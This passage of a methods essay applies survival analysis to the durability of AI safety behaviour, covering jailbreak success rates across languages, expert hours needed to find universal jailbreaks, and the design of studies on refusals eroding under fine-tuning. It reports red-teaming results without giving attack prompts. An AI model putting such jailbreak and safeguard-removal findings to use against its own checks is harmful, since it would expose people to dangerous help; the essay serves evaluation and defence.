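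| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, when chance alone would produce about one such interval. After a standard correction for 18 comparisons, only two differences remain clear. Telugu lowers the hazard for Qwen3-Next, and Urdu raises it for Gemini 3 Flash. The Urdu result only just passes, and it might not hold in an analysis that also accounted for the four wordings of each task being related.

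In the Telugu conversations, Qwen3-Next often seems to have tried to help but used its tools badly, so its output did not achieve the attacker's goal. Its lower hazard in Telugu therefore doesn't show that it refuses more firmly. A general lack of ability doesn't explain the difference, because it scored 76 out of 100 on harmless tasks in Telugu and 79 in English. Recording failed attempts to help separately from refusals would show how much of the lower hazard comes from refusal.

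Judge errors are a smaller concern here than in Topol's study. Human reviewers checked 570 verdicts on refusal and 260 on completed steps. The judges were right 98% of the time when they reported a refusal, and they caught 93% of all refusals. For completed steps, those figures were 99% and 94%.

Developers have begun to publish similar curves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the share of cases in which the model avoids giving unsafe help in all n attacks, which is equivalent to S(n). The attackers adjust over several turns, and OpenAI did not use them to train the model. The evaluation tests the model without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the product. GPT-6 Astra did better than OpenAI's earlier models.

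The same document also compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts. Astra refused 97.3% of them and Sol refused 5.8%. This comparison is less useful because OpenAI had other models write the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. The gap on newly written attacks could be much smaller.

### Hours of expert effort

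For well-defended systems, testers often report how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. This counts as a failure of the whole system, so each test gives one lifetime.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the safeguards against biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert effort on the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one. The institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

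The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on what the developer chose to guard against. Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack.

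In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tried. OpenAI updated the safeguards soon afterward, but the institute could not verify the final version.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no later figure in hours from the institute. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak severe enough to meet its criteria. That result is right-censored, but nobody can calculate a bound from it without knowing how many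 hours the organizations spent.

The time it takes to jailbreak a model depends on the attacker as well as the model. The hazard per hour is roughly the attempts per hour multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, and skill raises both. Suppose an expert tries ten ideas an hour with a 2% chance each, while a novice tries two with a 0.2% chance each. If these rates stay constant, the same model has a half-life of about 3.5 hours against the expert and 173 hours against the novice. The UK AI Security Institute likewise expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

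Earlier work also affects how long an attack takes. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known weakness, so its time excludes the hours other people spent discovering that weakness. For the later system, the expert had to develop a new attack. The ratio of 40 therefore compares applying a known method with inventing one. The later system is a real improvement for the defender, since the known method presumably no longer worked, but 40 isn't a ratio of two hazards. A team also gets better at breaking systems as it tests more of them, so a new model that takes as long to break as the last one may well be more durable.

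One lifetime from each system is weak evidence that the systems differ. If both had the same constant hazard per hour, their lifetimes would still differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. The difference would be more convincing if the hazard rose as an expert learned about the system, because lifetimes would then vary less. With a Weibull shape of 2, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time, but one attack on each system is too little data to estimate the shape.

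Automation makes an expert's hour harder to define. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how the institute's red team used an algorithm to send thousands of questions and prompts to a system that had refused to help. An expert supervising such a program makes far more attempts in an hour than one typing prompts by hand. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of GPT-6 Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, not counting the computing power the attacking models used.

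Testers may also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI's internal team could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, and the private organizations could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. Ordinary attackers see none of this and may be banned after repeated attempts, a competing risk that tests with approved access leave out.

Measuring attack effort in money puts human work and computing on one scale. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The results differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, so their lifetimes are right-censored at that amount. This is compatible with the UK institute's success against GPT-5.6 before its release,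 because OpenAI had since blocked the reported attacks and the two groups used different methods. A drawback of measuring in money is that the cost of breaking a model falls when computing gets cheaper or attack software improves, even if the model's weights and safeguards stay the same.

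## Planning and reporting a study of durability

Suppose a developer wants to know whether refusals last longer under a new method of safety training than under the old one when customers fine-tune the model on ordinary data. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* includes a small test of this kind. The team took models trained with its new method, plus a conventionally trained Llama 3 8B for reference, and fine-tuned them on 400 conversations, which in one condition were all harmless. It used three seeds and scored answers to 40 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning. The new safety behavior did not survive even the harmless data, but because the team tested each run only at the start and end, the results don't show when the behavior disappeared. The models also had different starting points, because the team had applied its method to a version of Llama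 whose refusals had already been removed.

### Decisions to make before the first run

A fuller study could start from these choices:

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Arms | One base model, given either the old or the new safety training |
| Fine-tuning | Ordinary instruction data, 64 examples per step, identical settings in both arms |
| Prompts | 300 harmful requests that both models refuse before fine-tuning |
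| Failure | The first checkpoint at which two judges both call the answer harmful |
| Clock | Gradient steps at a constant learning rate |
| Horizon | 640 steps, or nearly three passes through 14,624 examples |
| Stopping rule | Every run continues to step 640, whatever the tests show |
| Main comparison | Restricted mean survival time over the first 80 steps, the length of a typical customer's run in this example |

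Fixing these choices in advance stops the developer from picking the threshold or horizon that makes the new method look best. The stopping rule also means keeping every run in the data. Lee and colleagues excluded 18 of their 90 runs because the model still refused more than 20% of harmful requests after the attack. That makes sense in a study of what a successful attack changes, but in a study of durability, those are the longest-lasting runs. They belong in the data as censored runs, because leaving them out would raise the share of failed runs from 80% to 100%.

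The judges should have had no part in the safety training, because a model may have learned only to produce what one judge scores highly. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trains on one judge's scores and tests with another's.

Some verdicts will change by chance even with greedy decoding, as Larsen found. One control that needs little compute is to test each original model as many times as the fine-tuned ones, with no training in between. Any apparent failures in this control come from the decoding or the judges.

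### Where to put the checkpoints

The developer tests at steps 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The step number doubles from step 5 on, so those points are evenly spaced along the ln t axis in the plot of ln H against ln t. This takes 11 tests per run, whereas testing every ten steps would take 65 and still miss a collapse within the first five steps.

To see what tests at the end of each epoch would miss, suppose that 60% of prompts never fail under either method and that the rest have a constant hazard of 5% per step under the old method and 2% under the new one.

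| Step | Intact, old method | Intact, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 96% |
| 10 | 84% | 93% |
| 20 | 74% | 87% |
| 40 | 65% | 78% |
| 80 | 61% | 68% |
| 229 (end of epoch 1) | 60.0% | 60.4% |
| 457 (end of epoch 2) | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Vulnerable prompts last two and a half times as long with the new method. At the end of the first epoch, the difference is about one prompt in 300, so a researcher who tested only then would conclude that the new method has no effect.

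Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) show in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that models can become misaligned at very different points in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, and saved a checkpoint about every five steps of a 43-step epoch. Seven combinations of model and seed became significantly misaligned. Their last safe checkpoints ranged from step 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to step 36 for its base version. A test only at the end of the epoch would have recorded all seven as failures and missed this variation.

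Their "safe step" isn't quite a lifetime. It is the latest checkpoint without a statistically significant decline, so it would miss an earlier failure followed by a recovery, and a larger test might have detected the decline sooner. Even so, the study is a good argument for measuring honesty separately from other behavior. One run of the DeepSeek base model passed the general alignment test until step 36, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, had no safe checkpoint after step 3. (A study of honesty would also need a belief test.)

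In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also criticize studies that test only at the start and end. Their software tests a model on the same 100 questions every 100 steps, up to step 500. This can distinguish a model that fails at step 50 from one that fails at step 400, but not a failure at step 5 from one at step 95. In the example above, the first test would find 60% of prompts intact with the old method and 65% with the new one. By then, most of the difference between the methods would be gone.

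Customers of a commercial fine-tuning service may be unable to run a study of durability. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini for five epochs, OpenAI's service saved only the last three checkpoints. Harmfulness also fell, unlike in the open models, which suggests that OpenAI had added its own safeguards.

### Seeds and pairs

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, show how much results can depend on the random seed. They repeated three published attacks on TAR, the safeguard trained against simulated attacks, using its developers' code and settings and five different seeds for each attack. The developers had reported that accuracy on hazardous biology questions stayed near the guessing level of 25% after two of the attacks and reached about 45% after the third. In the new runs, the highest accuracy exceeded 60% for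 all three. The developers' figures were within the range of the new results, so they were not errors, but each came from a single run and results varied widely between seeds.

Many studies train with only one random seed because training costs more than testing. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives this reason for basing most of its results on one model. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, of which over half used seeds in a risky way and 24 relied on one fixed seed.

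Our developer runs ten seeds per arm and pairs them, so that seed 1 uses the same examples in the same order in both arms. Every run uses the same 300 prompts. The developer calculates the restricted mean for each run, then the difference within each pair. To get an interval for the average difference, the developer repeatedly draws ten pairs at random with replacement and recalculates the average. Ten pairs are few for this method, so a paired t-test on the ten differences is a useful check.

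Three pairs would be too few for even the simplest test, which counts how many pairs each method wins. If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all three pairs a quarter of the time. The chance of one method winning every pair falls to 6% with five pairs and 3% with six. A study therefore needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% level with this test.

To support a claim about the methods, and not just these two safety-trained models, the developer has to repeat the safety training too, for instance by making five models per arm and fine-tuning each twice. The unit to resample is then the safety-trained model.

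### How many failures the study needs

Suppose the developer also wants to know whether the hazard is constant. With no censoring, the standard error of the logarithm of the Weibull shape is about 0.78 / √d, where d is the number of independent failures. To have an 80% chance of telling a shape of 0.7 from 1 at the 5% level, the study needs

d = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.78 / ln(1/0.7)]² ≈ 37.5

or 38 failures. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. A shape of 0.5 would take only 10 failures to detect, but a shape of 0.9 would take 430.

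Censoring raises these numbers. The shape estimate depends on the spread of the log failure times, and a fixed horizon cuts off the longest ones, so each observed failure provides less information about it. If half the prompts are still intact at the horizon, we calculate that the 0.78 rises to 0.93, and the study needs 53 failures from 106 prompts. With very heavy censoring, the figure approaches 1, and the study needs 62 failures and many more prompts.

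Clustering raises them much further. With a correlation of 0.05 within runs, each run of 300 prompts is worth about 19 independent ones, so the 106 prompts become six runs. With a correlation of 0.2, each run is worth only about five prompts, and the study needs 22 runs. Adding prompts to each run hardly helps, because a run can never be worth more than 1 divided by the correlation. (This applies the design effect for an average to a shape, so it is only a rough guide.)

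For comparing two methods, the usual formula is Schoenfeld's:

d = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [p × (1 − p) × (ln HR)²]

where HR is the hazard ratio the study should be able to detect and p is the share of units in one arm. With equal arms, detecting a halved hazard takes 66 failures, and a ratio of 0.7 takes 247. *Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies the formula to a heart-failure trial with a ratio of about 0.85 and arrives at 1,156 events.

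These are counts of failures, and the study needs more units than failures because some units will be censored. *A sample size planning approach* divides the required number of failures by the share of units that are not censored, so if 40% of prompts fail by the horizon, 66 failures require 165 independent prompts. When there are competing risks, *Analysis and design of randomised clinical trials involving competing risks endpoints* also requires the expected share of failures from the main cause. If incoherence accounts for a fifth of all endings, a study that requires 66 compliance failures needs about 83 endings.

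With the planned ten runs per arm, if 40% of prompts fail and the correlation is 0.05, the study can detect a hazard ratio of about 0.63 or lower. If the correlation is 0.2, it can detect only a ratio of about 0.41 or lower, so it could easily miss a method that halves the hazard. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, so the developer should first run a small pilot with the old method and use the result to set the number of seeds. Pairing may somewhat reduce the number needed.

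### Which summary to report

The two methods from the checkpoint example look very different depending on the summary:

| Summary | Old method | New method | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share intact after 20 steps | 74% | 87% | Advising a customer who plans 20 steps |
| Restricted mean over 80 steps | 56 steps | 64 steps | Comparing methods over a typical run |
| Restricted mean over 640 steps | 392 steps | 404 steps | Comparing methods over the longest runs |
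| Pooled hazard ratio, first step | – | 0.4 | Estimating the effect on the risk at that step |
| Pooled hazard ratio, after 40 steps | – | 1.2 | The same, among prompts still intact |

The hazard ratio is the riskiest choice for a headline result. Heterogeneity pushes it above 1 here, as in the earlier Cox example, and a single average ratio would depend on how long the study lasted. A restricted mean has a clear meaning even if the survival curves cross, but its horizon has to match the use the reader cares about.

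If models also become incoherent, the study should report the cumulative incidence of each outcome. Dahlgren and Muhamed instead multiply a safety score by a capability score at every checkpoint, then calculate the area under the resulting curve. This rightly penalizes a model that is safe only because it has stopped working. TAR ranks last of their 11 models because its capability score is very low, even though its safety score is high. But the product alone doesn't show which score fell.

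Small differences in this measure also mean little. Changing the number of examples per step from eight to four moved the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.314 to 0.292. The paper describes this as stability, since scores across models range from 0.145 to 0.358. But the best of the three tested defenses beat the undefended model by only 0.005, and the models in second to fifth place are within 0.018 of each other. Both gaps are smaller than the 0.022 shift from changing the number of examples, so I would not rank any of these.

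### Beyond the longest run

If a study ends at step 640, when 10% of prompts have failed, it has no data on later steps, so any forecast of the share that will have failed by step 6,400 depends on the curve the researcher chooses.

| Assumption about the hazard | Intact at step 6,400 |
|---|---|
| No remaining prompt can fail | 90% |
| Weibull, shape 0.7 | 59% |
| Constant | 35% |
| Weibull, shape 1.5 | 4% |

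With few failures, all four curves could fit the observed data reasonably well. A narrow interval around one forecast would be misleading, because it covers uncertainty about that curve's parameters but not about which curve is right. If long runs matter, the developer should extend a few runs, chosen at random before training starts. Otherwise the report should give several forecasts or none.

Results may not carry over to other training settings. Qi, Wei and colleagues took an attack on TAR that sometimes failed, lengthened its warm-up from 30 to 100 steps, and let the learning rate decline afterward. The attack then succeeded consistently. They recommend that developers state exactly which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand. They compare this to the certification of safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15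 minutes. A similar claim for safety training would specify the fine-tuning data, settings and number of steps, and the share of refusals that remain afterward.

### What to publish

Bouke, whose audit found no agent evaluation with every field needed for a full analysis, proposes a minimum record with one row per attempt. The equivalent for fine-tuning has one row for each prompt at each checkpoint of each run. For 20 runs, 300 prompts and 11 checkpoints, that is 66,000 rows, small enough for a spreadsheet. Other researchers could refit the results if developers published:

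- the outcome for every prompt at every checkpoint, including prompts that never failed and tests after a first failure
- labels for the run, seed, arm, prompt, gradient step and number of examples seen
- each judge's verdict, with refusal, deflection, compliance and incoherence kept apart
- the reason each run ended, and the stopping rule set in advance
- the training code, data order and learning-rate schedule
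- human labels for a sample of answers from several checkpoints

The answers are useful for testing new judges, but some may contain instructions that work. Developers can publish the verdicts openly and share the full answers only with researchers who ask for them.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no public fine-tuning dataset with all of this. Topol and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* have both released code and materials, but they studied models with fixed weights. Schreiber and Goldstein's table of safe steps gives usable lifetimes for the runs that failed but omits the rest.

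Dahlgren and Muhamed's public code is the closest thing to a ready-made tool. It fine-tunes a model and tests it on fixed questions along the way. Users set the interval between tests in a configuration file, so the closely spaced early checkpoints require changing only one line. The built-in tests are multiple-choice, so a study of refusal would have to add its own prompts and judges.
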